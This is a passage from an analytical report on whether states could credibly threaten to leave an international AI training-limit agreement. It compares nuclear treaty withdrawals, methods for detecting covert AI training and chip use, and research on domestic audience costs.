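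The moratorium also shows the difference between the two threats introduced at the beginning. The United States stayed in despite the lack of verification, even with the Pentagon pressing for tests, but it responded within days to a breach that everyone could see. Nobody can say how it would have responded to strong but incomplete evidence of secret underground tests, which is the situation most like an uninspected training limit.

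### Four treaties compared

Later threats were to leave written treaties, most of which had better verification. Russia suspended New START and never formally withdrew, but the suspension raises many of the same questions as a withdrawal would.

| Case | Demand or complaint | What others could verify | Visible preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 | Less pressure for inspections; an end to US–South Korean exercises | Inspectors had found discrepancies but could not visit two suspected sites | A working reactor and a plutonium plant | North Korea halted its exit and later won a deal |
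| North Korea and the same treaty, 2003 | Security guarantees from the United States | Very little after inspectors left | Removal of seals and cameras | It left, and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| United States and the ABM Treaty, 2001–02 | Freedom to build missile defences | Cheating was not the issue | Interceptor tests and site work in Alaska | It left after six months' notice |
| United States and the INF Treaty, 2018–19 | Destruction of a Russian missile | The missile existed, but its range was disputed | Research on a similar American missile | It left, and Russia kept the missile |
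| Russia and New START, 2023–26 | An end to Western support for Ukraine | Less after inspections stopped | Refusal of inspections | Limits outlasted inspections until expiry |

North Korea is the clearest example of a threat that brought a reward. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, asked to visit two undeclared sites after its samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. In March North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It halted its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended, after the United States agreed to direct talks and gave assurances against the use of force. The crisis returned in 1994, when North Korea unloaded reactor fuel from which it could extract plutonium for bombs. That October it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme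 in return for fuel oil and two new reactors.

North Korea's notice of withdrawal probably wasn't enough by itself to win that deal. The country already had a reactor and fuel, so its treaty partners could see what it would do outside the treaty. It was also using the threat to resist verification, unlike a government that demands inspectors.

The second crisis moved faster. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme, and fuel deliveries stopped. In December North Korea removed the inspectors' seals and cameras, then expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. These acts were better evidence that it meant to leave than the 1993 letter had been, because North Korea could no longer prove its compliance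 and was preparing to restart its reactor.

President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because he wanted to build defences against long-range missiles, which the treaty restricted, and not because of any cheating. In May 2001 he said publicly that the United States had to move beyond the treaty. Russia would not agree to the changes he wanted, and in October the Pentagon postponed some tests because they might have broken the treaty. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and work on missile silos in Alaska began two days later.

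Bush's threat to leave the ABM Treaty was easy to believe because the treaty blocked missile defenses his government was already funding. Russia disliked the decision but did not start a new arms race over it. It declared itself no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force, and it had already signed a new agreement to cut warheads. A leading power may be more willing to leave an agreement if it expects such a mild response.

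The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the closest test of a threat to leave if the other side cheats. The 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia later admitted the missile existed but said its range was only 480 kilometres. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. In February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended that August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile of its own.

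This threat was sincere, but it failed. American officials said that Russia had begun flight tests in the late 2000s, so about ten years passed before the United States left. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, that delay is slightly too long for the threat to deter even patient leaders from cheating. The example's payoffs were invented, but a state that can expect to benefit from cheating for ten years has little reason to worry about the punishment. President Trump had also announced in October 2018, before his government issued the 60-day deadline, that he would leave, and he complained that the treaty did not bind China. Russian leaders may have thought that complying wouldn't persuade him to stay.

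Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) traces the dispute. Russia had halted on-site inspections in August 2022, and the United States had formally accused it of non-compliance in January 2023. The United States also said it would keep to the limits. In June 2023 it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

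New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States had not formally accepted when the treaty lapsed, and Trump called for a new treaty. A few days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. This returned the two countries to something like the arrangement of 1959, with conditional promises and no inspectors. Satellites can still count missile silos and submarines, but they can't see how many warheads each missile carries.

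In three of these five episodes, the government threatening to leave wanted to escape a restriction or an inspection. In the Russian case, the dispute was over a war. Only the INF dispute began with a complaint about cheating, and no episode began with a demand to add inspections to a treaty that lacked them. These episodes therefore provide more evidence about governments that find a limit inconvenient than about governments that fear being cheated.

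Inspections don't always keep a state in an agreement either. Wasil and colleagues also examine the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 even though international inspectors continued to report that Iran was complying. Some American critics feared that the inspectors might miss secret work. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no formal verification. The Soviet Union could cheat unobserved, so it had no need to threaten to leave. It remained a member while running a secret biological weapons programme, which defectors later exposed.

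### Counting withdrawals and threats

A few cases can't show how often states carry out such threats, so larger counts are useful. By Helfer's figures in the previous section, withdrawals affected only about 3.5 per cent of multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Totals depend heavily on definitions. A narrower collection of treaties for 1945 to 2010 contains 572 unilateral withdrawals and 74,255 ratifications, or fewer than eight withdrawals per thousand ratifications.

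Withdrawals from international organisations show a similar pattern. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, use a dataset of 488 exits since 1914, or four or five a year. They find that withdrawals are not becoming more common and that many countries eventually return. They say withdrawal is often a last attempt to win changes that a government has failed to get from the inside.

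That description fits a government that keeps demanding verification. But an organisation can readmit a member on much the same terms, whereas the United States has not returned to the ABM or INF treaties.

The *ExitUS Dataset* counts more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew its support from an agreement or organisation. That is about a third of the worldwide total of 488, which covers a longer period. The US count is high largely because withdrawing support is a broader category than giving up membership of an organisation, so the two totals can't be used to calculate the US share of all exits.

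Most organisations survive when members leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in an earlier paper, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, that one in six withdrawals is followed by the end of the organisation. They think a single departure rarely causes this, since the remaining members can adapt or work more closely together. The departure of a dominant regional power can even prompt reform. But a limit between the United States and China would have no purpose if either left.

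These counts all start from exits and leave out governments that threatened to leave but stayed, so they don't give the share of threats that governments carried out. *Between Crisis and Revival* looks at both threats and exits in regional organisations and finds that the changes that follow often strengthen the organisation. That suggests a threat can lead to reform, but the government that made it may not have wanted a stronger organisation. To measure how often threats get governments what they demanded, researchers would have to record each demand and compare it with the outcome.

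### Why successful threats are hard to see

When a government's threat to leave succeeds, it stays in the agreement, so a count of withdrawals misses the threat. Suppose that 100 governments threaten to leave and half of them mean it. Their partners can usually tell which ones are sincere, and they give in to 40 of the sincere governments and 10 of the bluffers. The other 10 sincere governments leave, and the other 40 bluffers stay. A researcher who studied only the refused demands would find that governments carried out 20 per cent of their threats and might conclude that most threats were empty, although half were sincere.

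The bias can also run the other way. A government that has decided to leave may say nothing beforehand, as Trager's work suggests and as the Soviet Union mostly did in 1961. But a researcher who looks only at famous exits will find many earlier warnings, because people search old speeches for them after an exit and forget similar speeches by governments that stayed.

Private threats are even harder to count. Khrushchev's conversation with McCloy was confidential, and historians can read it only because the record has been released. A list of documents from the State Department's *August 1961* shows that Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, was writing about a possible presidential announcement of new tests a week before the Soviet broadcast. If Khrushchev had waited, Kennedy might have resumed testing first, or he might have dropped the idea and left almost no public trace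 that he had considered it.

Signed arms limits are also a biased sample, because states tend to sign agreements that they can check or whose violation they could tolerate. Treaties with no verification and very high stakes are therefore rare. The nearest examples are the nuclear test moratorium and the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union deceived its partners in both.

### How warheads differ from training runs

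Several of these governments relied on physical signs that AI training might not provide. Other countries can detect fallout from nuclear explosions, track missile tests with radar and satellites, and spot missile silos during the months they take to build. A forbidden training run might look the same from outside as permitted work in the same building.

States also had to wait for the benefits of leaving. North Korea tested its first bomb almost four years after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States installed its first interceptor in Alaska two years after the ABM Treaty ended. Even the quick American underground test in 1961 came two weeks after the Soviet breach. A government that already had enough chips could within days exceed a limit as low as the MIRI draft's, which would leave its partners far less time to make a last offer or catch up.

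A prepared government could benefit from leaving a training limit almost at once, which makes its threat to leave more believable in one respect. But that speed also makes cheating more attractive and gives others less time to notice preparations.

A state could also gain more by breaking a limit on AI training than one on warheads. A few dozen warheads above New START's ceiling of 1,550 would barely change what Russia or the United States could do in a war, so both could keep observing the ceiling without much fear of being cheated. One much larger training run might produce a model with important new abilities, or a disappointing one, and rival states might not find out which until later. The restraint that the two countries promised after their inspections ended is therefore weak evidence that either would show similar restraint with AI.

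## How well cheating can be detected and how fast training can resume

A government that threatens to leave if others cheat must be able to detect the cheating and to resume training after leaving. As of late 2026, countries would probably notice a rival's large new data centre but could miss a small hidden one, and they have no proven way to check what a rival's known chips are computing. But a country that already has chips in use could resume training quickly.

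### What other countries can see from outside

Wasil and colleagues sort ten ways of detecting forbidden training by how much cooperation they require from the suspected country. Five require none: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, measurements of electricity use, customs records and financial records. A government with good intelligence services could use these today, with or without a treaty.

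Satellites are good at detecting large data centres because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and removing that heat takes bulky equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this sign weakens as sites get smaller.

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Known data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
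| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. These results apply only if nobody is trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research suggests.

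Electricity use is a weaker sign, and getting the records takes either the local power company's cooperation or espionage. A steady load of 10 megawatts is unusual for an office but normal for a cryptocurrency mine. The United States has identified 137 such mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as a site with 100 H100s. Wasil and colleagues note that analysts could roughly estimate a data centre's FLOP from its electricity use, but probably only well enough to catch large violations.

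Epoch AI, a research group that maps large data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images, admits that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much they use, 404 Media reports in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which draws on Epoch's project, recommends satellite images as one verification method among several.

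Some hiding places remain almost unstudied. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether anyone could build undersea sites large enough to train frontier models.

### Following the chips

Chips may be easier to track than data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips fairly easily, but millions are already in use. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Epoch has located the data centres that house just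 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

A researcher at MIRI, defending the group's draft agreement, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. If the hidden stock is small, a high treaty limit is much safer than a low one. By the arithmetic in the first section, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a day but would need about three years to reach 10^27. With 500,000, a state could reach 10^27 in a little over three weeks, but no single state is likely to control all the unmonitored chips, which would have many owners in many countries.

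Location checks could help inspectors track chips after they are sold. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published by Transformer, describes how they work. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

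Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, but few chips use anything like it yet. CBS News reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* that Nvidia plans to check customers' sites after delivery and to make some foreign cloud companies use its tracking tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of Epoch's total.

American law may soon require a way to locate exported chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to put the Chip Security Act, which contains this requirement, in the annual defence bill, but the bill has not yet passed. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable, but Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Infobae's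 *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Infobae also notes that the system could locate a diverted chip but not switch it off.

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its licensing rules because customers could rent advanced chips remotely from data centres in third countries, as CBS News reports in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. These measures enforce American export controls. China would be very unlikely to accept an American company's software as proof that the United States was complying with a treaty, so the parties would need tools that both had examined.

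### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors could start work as soon as a government let them in. Scher and Thiergart would have them count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to ensure that none leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a practice from nuclear inspections, checking a building's design so that its owner can't hide a room full of undeclared equipment. These methods would catch someone who moved or concealed chips at a known site, but by themselves they wouldn't catch a forbidden training run on chips that stayed in place.

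Visits to suspected sites are harder to arrange, partly because there could be so many such sites. If analysts examined 20,000 sites with enough electricity to run 100 H100s and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, they would want to visit 200 innocent sites, some perhaps on military bases, to find one that was breaking the treaty.

An insider could save them much of that trouble by reporting a small project that satellites would miss, and wouldn't need their government's permission to do so. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective and useful for checking many kinds of claim. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that follow from their evidence. Three informants shared $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank settled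 the case for $415 million in 2016. The US Senate has now passed a bill to reward reports of illegal chip exports, as Senator Mark Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

These programmes pay people to report to American authorities, whose protection they can count on. An engineer in a secret state project who talked to a foreign inspector could face prison or worse, and money might not outweigh that risk.

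A secret project would, however, have to recruit from a small group of researchers. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of their current rate. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that a government might struggle to hire such people for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Hiring will become less useful for detecting secret projects as AI systems do more of the research.

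### Checking what chips compute

Inspectors who know about a data centre still have to tell permitted work there from forbidden training. Harack and colleagues pessimistically assume that developers will be able to spread training across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. Their estimate of a few years, mentioned earlier, already allows for these problems, but they don't think states could verify rules on data-centre computing today.

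In one proposed scheme, hardware in the inspected data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data and software in use. The code reveals nothing about the data, but it lets the inspected state prove later that the data it hands over is the original. The state sends the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Software there tests whether the work obeyed the rules, and the other side learns only the result.

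The codes could come from confidential computing, a security feature that some leading AI chips already have, or from new equipment attached to the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might develop and install equipment outside the chips in as little as several months, though nobody knows how hard this would be on a large scale. Building new verification features into the chips would take years, and a rival could not easily confirm that the features had no secret purpose.

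Scher and Thiergart describe a more piecemeal approach, in which a data centre would record how it used each chip and inspectors would rerun some of the work to check the records. The data centre would pass if the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. They also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links, but its links to everything else would be just fast enough to send answers to users and too slow for large-scale training. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the code. A secure processor added to each chip might take less than two years to design and test, but most of the methods Scher and Thiergart review need years of research first.

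Experts disagree about whether and how soon hardware could verify AI work between rival states. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the most optimistic estimate is two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it's impossible. Harack, Trager and Scher took part in the board's discussions, so its brief is not a fully independent check on their own reports. No two rival governments are known to have tried such hardware on each other.

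One verification method that already works is for the owners to turn the chips off and for inspectors to confirm that they have no power. But the country then loses all the income and services the chips provided, so a government might accept a shutdown for a few weeks during a dispute, though probably not for years.

### Smaller clusters and better algorithms

Most of these methods work better for large clusters than for small ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers could exceed some proposed limits by spreading training over many small sites, and recommends tighter registration rules, chip tracking, financial investigations and whistleblower programmes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing in scale.

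Better algorithms cause the same problem. The threefold yearly saving in computation mentioned earlier is the lowest of the estimates that Barnett cites, and the highest is sixtyfold. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes a cluster of 10,000 H100s today, which satellites would probably find. A cluster of 1,000, with cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's, would be enough in about two years at the slower rate or seven months at the faster one.

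Members could lower the limit each year to keep up with better algorithms, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites. Members could also restrict research, as the MIRI draft does. Chip controls alone wouldn't stop this research, because according to early work that MIRI cites, researchers developed about two-thirds of recent algorithmic advances with less computing power than sixteen H100s provide. MIRI suggests placing auditors inside AI companies, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every power plant. It has not yet settled on a definition of the research it wants to ban or a way to verify the ban.

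In Gan's model, governments have less and less time to respond because their rivals keep adding chips. Better algorithms would shorten that time even if nobody added chips, and would make monitoring harder. A threat to leave if others cheat is therefore likely to be most credible in a treaty's early years.

### What an alarm does to a threat

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its partner is cheating. Its monitors raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time if the partner is cheating and 10 per cent of the time if the partner is honest. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured how well all the methods would work together against a state that was hiding something.

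In 100 cases like this, the partner cheats in 30, and the monitors raise an alarm in 24 of those. The partner is honest in the other 70, and the monitors raise a false alarm in 7. So 24 of the 31 alarms are correct, and an alarm raises the estimated chance of cheating from 30 per cent to about 77 per cent. The partner cheats in 6 of the 69 cases without an alarm, so the absence of an alarm lowers the estimate to about 9 per cent.

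In the earlier bargaining example, leaving was better only when the chance of cheating was above 50 per cent, so this government leaves after an alarm and stays otherwise. Without monitors, its estimate of that chance would remain at 30 per cent, and it would stay whatever its partner did. Monitoring raises the value of its membership from 1 to about 3.6, even if its partner's behaviour doesn't change.

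Its partner's behaviour would probably change. In the example of reciprocal exit, compliance was worth 10 to a state, undetected cheating 20 and an open race −5. If the partner cheats, it has a one-in-five chance of getting 20 and otherwise gets −5, which averages 0 (ignoring what it gains before the alarm). If it complies, it has a one-in-ten chance of losing the agreement to a false alarm and averages 8.5, so complying is better. With this rate of false alarms, the threat to leave deters the partner as long as the monitors detect more than 46 per cent of cheating.

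However, deterrence can weaken itself. Once the threat has worked for a while, the government may think its partner is only 10 per cent likely to cheat. An alarm would then raise its estimate only to 47 per cent, so it would dismiss the alarm as probably false and stay in the agreement. A partner that expects this can try cheating again. With these rates, a single alarm makes the government leave only if it already puts the chance of cheating above 11 per cent.

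A second, independent alarm would solve this problem. Together, the two alarms would raise an initial estimate of the probability of cheating from 10 per cent to 88 per cent. A government that fears a race and would leave only if its estimate exceeded 80 per cent would also need a second alarm. If its initial estimate were 30 per cent, one alarm would raise it to only 77 per cent, while two would raise it to 96 per cent. But the two alarms must come from methods that do not make the same mistakes. A satellite image and an engineer's testimony could count as two alarms, while two agencies' misreadings of the same image would count as one.

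If an honest partner has a 10 per cent chance each year of setting off a false alarm, it has a 41 per cent chance of setting off at least one during a five-year pause such as Plan A's. A government that left after every alarm would therefore be quite likely to abandon an honest partner. It would do better to respond to the first alarm by demanding a visit. Better monitoring would also help, but governments in Gan's model will pay no more for it than they gain from cooperating.

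### Inspections that expose too much

Even a state that is complying may refuse inspection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is the monitoring it requires. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may help their own government attack or outcompete it. A deal is possible only if some amount of access satisfies the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms rivalries between the world wars, and the Cold War.

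AI inspections could reveal valuable algorithms, military uses of AI or the model itself. Rivals considering sabotage could also use a full list of a country's data centres to choose targets. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, worry about American and Chinese companies renting space in the same building, where an intruder could walk in and plant a spying device. An official inspector would have similar opportunities, so the Soviet fear of inspectors would be reasonable here too.

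The neutral data centre and the cryptographic commitments are meant to avoid this problem by letting a rival confirm that work was legal without seeing it. Other methods also reveal less than a full inspection. A location check might show only roughly where a chip is, and limits on connections don't require access to code. The UN board warns that confidential computing probably isn't secure against every attack a state could mount. A government might trust it to protect a company's product but not its own military plans.

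These methods work best at declared sites. A search for undeclared chips may lead to a military base, and cryptography can't prove that a locked building is empty. Barnett notes that even a state that has declared all its chips has to convince its rivals that it has done so. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment now, so that future inspections pose less of a security risk. Armies that have already put AI chips in secret facilities may not want to move them.

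Privacy-preserving methods could also make it easier to interpret a partner's refusal to be verified. A refusal justifies leaving only if honest partners rarely refuse, and an honest partner has less reason to refuse a check that conceals its secrets. A government would therefore make its threat to withdraw more credible by offering such a check first, because a partner that still refuses looks more suspicious.

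### How quickly a country could train again

A country that withdraws from a training limit might not have to start from nothing. The MIRI draft keeps existing chips in service, so a government that withdrew could switch them back to training if it ignored the draft's requirement to give them up.

Suppose a state that withdraws has 100,000 H100s in a well-connected cluster. These would perform 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, 10^25 in a little over a day and 10^27 in about four months. A million H100s would reach 10^27 in about 12 days. Engineers would first have to adapt the software and connections, which might take days in a cluster originally built for training and much longer in one designed only to serve users. If the treaty had required slow links between groups of chips, engineers would have to replace those links too.

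The government would probably also have its old models. Barnett argues that no state could prove that it had deleted every copy of a model, because the files are easy to copy. The largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Engineers could therefore continue training the last model instead of starting from scratch. If the country had stored a stronger model than the treaty allowed it to use, it could start using it almost at once.

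Staff are harder to hold in reserve, as Kennedy warned about his nuclear laboratories, but AI companies could keep their engineers working on permitted products. MIRI's researcher imagines OpenAI only building products from existing models. Its engineers would keep many useful skills, but after several years without frontier research, they would probably need time to experiment before they could train a much better model.

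A country with chips, staff and stored models could probably exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP within days or weeks of deciding to. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take perhaps five months in all. A country that had to build a data centre first would need another four to 12 months, even if it could buy the chips immediately. Existing chips therefore matter most under a low limit, because under a high one the training itself takes months.

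Under a low limit, a government could carry out its threat almost immediately if it ignored the notice period. It would have to take the chips away from paying customers, which would be expensive and obvious. Inspectors in its data centres would also see the change, so its partners would have some warning, which they would not get if it cheated in a hidden data centre.

Resuming training quickly can't make up for slow detection. If monitors take a year to discover a secret project, a government that resumes training the next day still starts a year after the cheater.

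### When readiness helps a threat

Political scientists say a country has nuclear latency when it could build a nuclear weapon but hasn't. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) examines how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran used this ability to seek concessions from the superpowers. A country with too little capacity can't credibly threaten to build a bomb, but more capacity did not always help these countries, because a country with too much can't credibly promise not to build one. According to Volpe, the capacity is most useful around the point where a country can produce the material for a bomb.

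A government that wants its partners to accept inspectors has to convince them that it could return to large-scale training if they refused, and that it would keep to the limit if they agreed. In the earlier example, a reserve of chips and power lowered the probability of cheating at which leaving became worthwhile from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. With that reserve, the government would leave after a single alarm if it had already thought its partner at least 7 per cent likely to be cheating, rather than 11 per cent.

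The government's partners, however, might see the reserve as preparation to cheat. Suppose their estimate of the chance that it is cheating rises from 30 per cent to 60. Without monitors, they would leave the agreement before the government had used its threat. If the monitors described above were in place and detected nothing, the estimate would fall from 60 per cent to 25, and the partners would stay. A visible reserve is therefore safer to keep when others can check how it is used, but a government that is demanding verification usually can't rely on such checks yet.

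Whether the chips are declared or hidden also matters. A large cluster that serves users in a declared data centre has an obvious purpose besides preparing to leave the treaty. A hidden reserve gives a government no bargaining power until others learn of it, and they will then reasonably treat it as evidence of cheating. Barnett warns that states may stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect so that they can keep some outside its controls. Other states will find it hard to tell whether a government did this to protect itself or to cheat.

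The United States has so many chips that other countries could easily believe a threat to resume training but would find its promise of restraint harder to trust. China is probably in a similar position under a low limit on training. Threats from countries with few chips are harder to believe, because leaving would bring them little unless they could buy or rent more.

Great powers could make their promises more believable by ensuring that training would take longer to resume. Connecting chips with slow links would cause such a delay, since engineers would have to replace the links in front of inspectors. But the delay would also weaken a government's threat to respond to cheating and, in Gan's model, shorten the period in which cooperation is possible.

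## Whether publics, legislatures and companies hold leaders to a threat

A government with good intelligence and plenty of chips could carry out a threat to leave an agreement limiting AI training, but it might prefer not to. Its partners will want to know whether anyone at home would punish its leader for backing down, or could stop the leader from leaving. The earlier worked example used an invented number for the audience cost, and political scientists disagree about how large such costs are in practice.

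### The price of backing down

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. Bluffers tend to back down early, while the audience cost is low, so a leader who has not backed down probably means the threat, or has gone too far to back down.

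The audience cost comes on top of whatever the leader loses in the dispute itself. Fearon expected democratic leaders to face higher audience costs because they answer to voters, which would make their threats more believable.

If he is right, a president who mentions leaving a training limit in one interview could drop the idea with little embarrassment. Repeating the demand for a year, naming a date and giving formal notice would each make backing down more embarrassing.

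But voters can punish a retreat only if they can recognise one. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs depend on a free press, because the public otherwise cannot reliably learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. If a president threatened to leave an agreement unless inspections began by a deadline, reporters could easily check whether they had. If the threat was to leave over cheating that nobody could detect, even a free press would struggle to show that staying was a retreat.

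### Experiments on empty threats

Leaders who expect to be punished for a bluff tend not to bluff, so audience costs are hard to find in historical records. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) avoided this problem by having about 1,100 American adults judge an imaginary crisis in which one country invaded another. In one version the US president stayed out, and in others the president threatened to use force but did nothing when the invasion continued. The empty threat lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points, and the penalty was larger when the president escalated further before backing down.

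In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) gave a similar scenario to 2,226 Americans recruited in 2014 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They added a version in which the president promises to stay out and then fights. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information and that military experts agreed with the decision.

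| What the president first said | What the president then did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would use force | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would use force | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Would use force | Used force | 53% |
| Would stay out | Used force | 41% |
| Would stay out | Used force, citing new information | 51% |

Backing out of a threat lowered the president's popularity by 22 points, and breaking a promise of restraint lowered it by 12. The sample was much younger than the American public, although the results were similar across the groups that Levy and colleagues checked. A president who used new information to explain a retreat was more popular than one who had never made a threat.

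A president who signs an AI treaty and then threatens to leave it must break either the threat, by staying, or the promise of restraint, by leaving. If the penalties for both carried over from war to treaties, which is a large assumption, the president would lose 22 points by staying and 12 by leaving, so the threat would add a net incentive of only 10 points to leave. That incentive would be stronger if voters saw nothing wrong with using a legal withdrawal clause.

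A president might avoid either penalty by citing new intelligence, which would be easy to do under a treaty without inspections. The president could say that secret reports were reassuring enough to stay or alarming enough to leave, and voters couldn't check.

The penalties may also partly reflect dislike of the threat itself, because both experiments compare a president who threatened and retreated with one who never threatened. Voters who value an AI treaty might object when the president first threatened to leave it, then feel relieved when the president backed down.

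Leaders care whether backing down would be more unpopular than going ahead. Trager and Vavreck (2011) note in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare audience costs with the political damage from going to war. Trager and Vavreck therefore measured approval after every outcome, including war. A president who left an agreement limiting AI training might similarly lose more support over a later AI accident than by quietly staying in.

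### When the promise is an agreement

Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) describes an experiment on trade restrictions that break an international agreement. Respondents with firm views on trade cared little about the agreement, while those without firm views disapproved strongly of breaking it. If people judge AI the same way, treaty promises will mostly influence voters who haven't made up their minds about the technology, and the number of such voters may fall as AI becomes a bigger political issue.

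Leaders can also change how voters see the other side. Experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China suggest that talk of a trading partner's broken promises makes people trust that country less. A government that wanted to leave an AI treaty could prepare its public by accusing its partner of cheating, and it would need little evidence if nobody could check the claim.

There is little research on AI itself. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a study by the AI policy research centre GovAI, tested whether short messages about an arms race changed Americans' views. Most had little effect, but one that warned of the risks of such a race reduced support for more US investment in military AI by 27 per cent. No published experiment seems to have tested how voters would treat a president who left an AI agreement, or one who threatened to leave and then stayed.

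### What happened in real crises

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoid clear threats to keep their options open. Those who do back down can say that the opponent's action wasn't what they had warned against, or that a concession on another issue was enough. A president who had threatened to leave an agreement limiting training over inspections could accept a few site visits, or a working group on verification, and claim success.

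Snyder and Borghard also think that the public cares more about the policy than about whether a leader's words and actions match. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. If most Americans wanted to keep an AI treaty, they would probably forgive a president who threatened to leave and then stayed. If they had always disliked the treaty, they would punish a president for staying, even one who had never threatened to leave.

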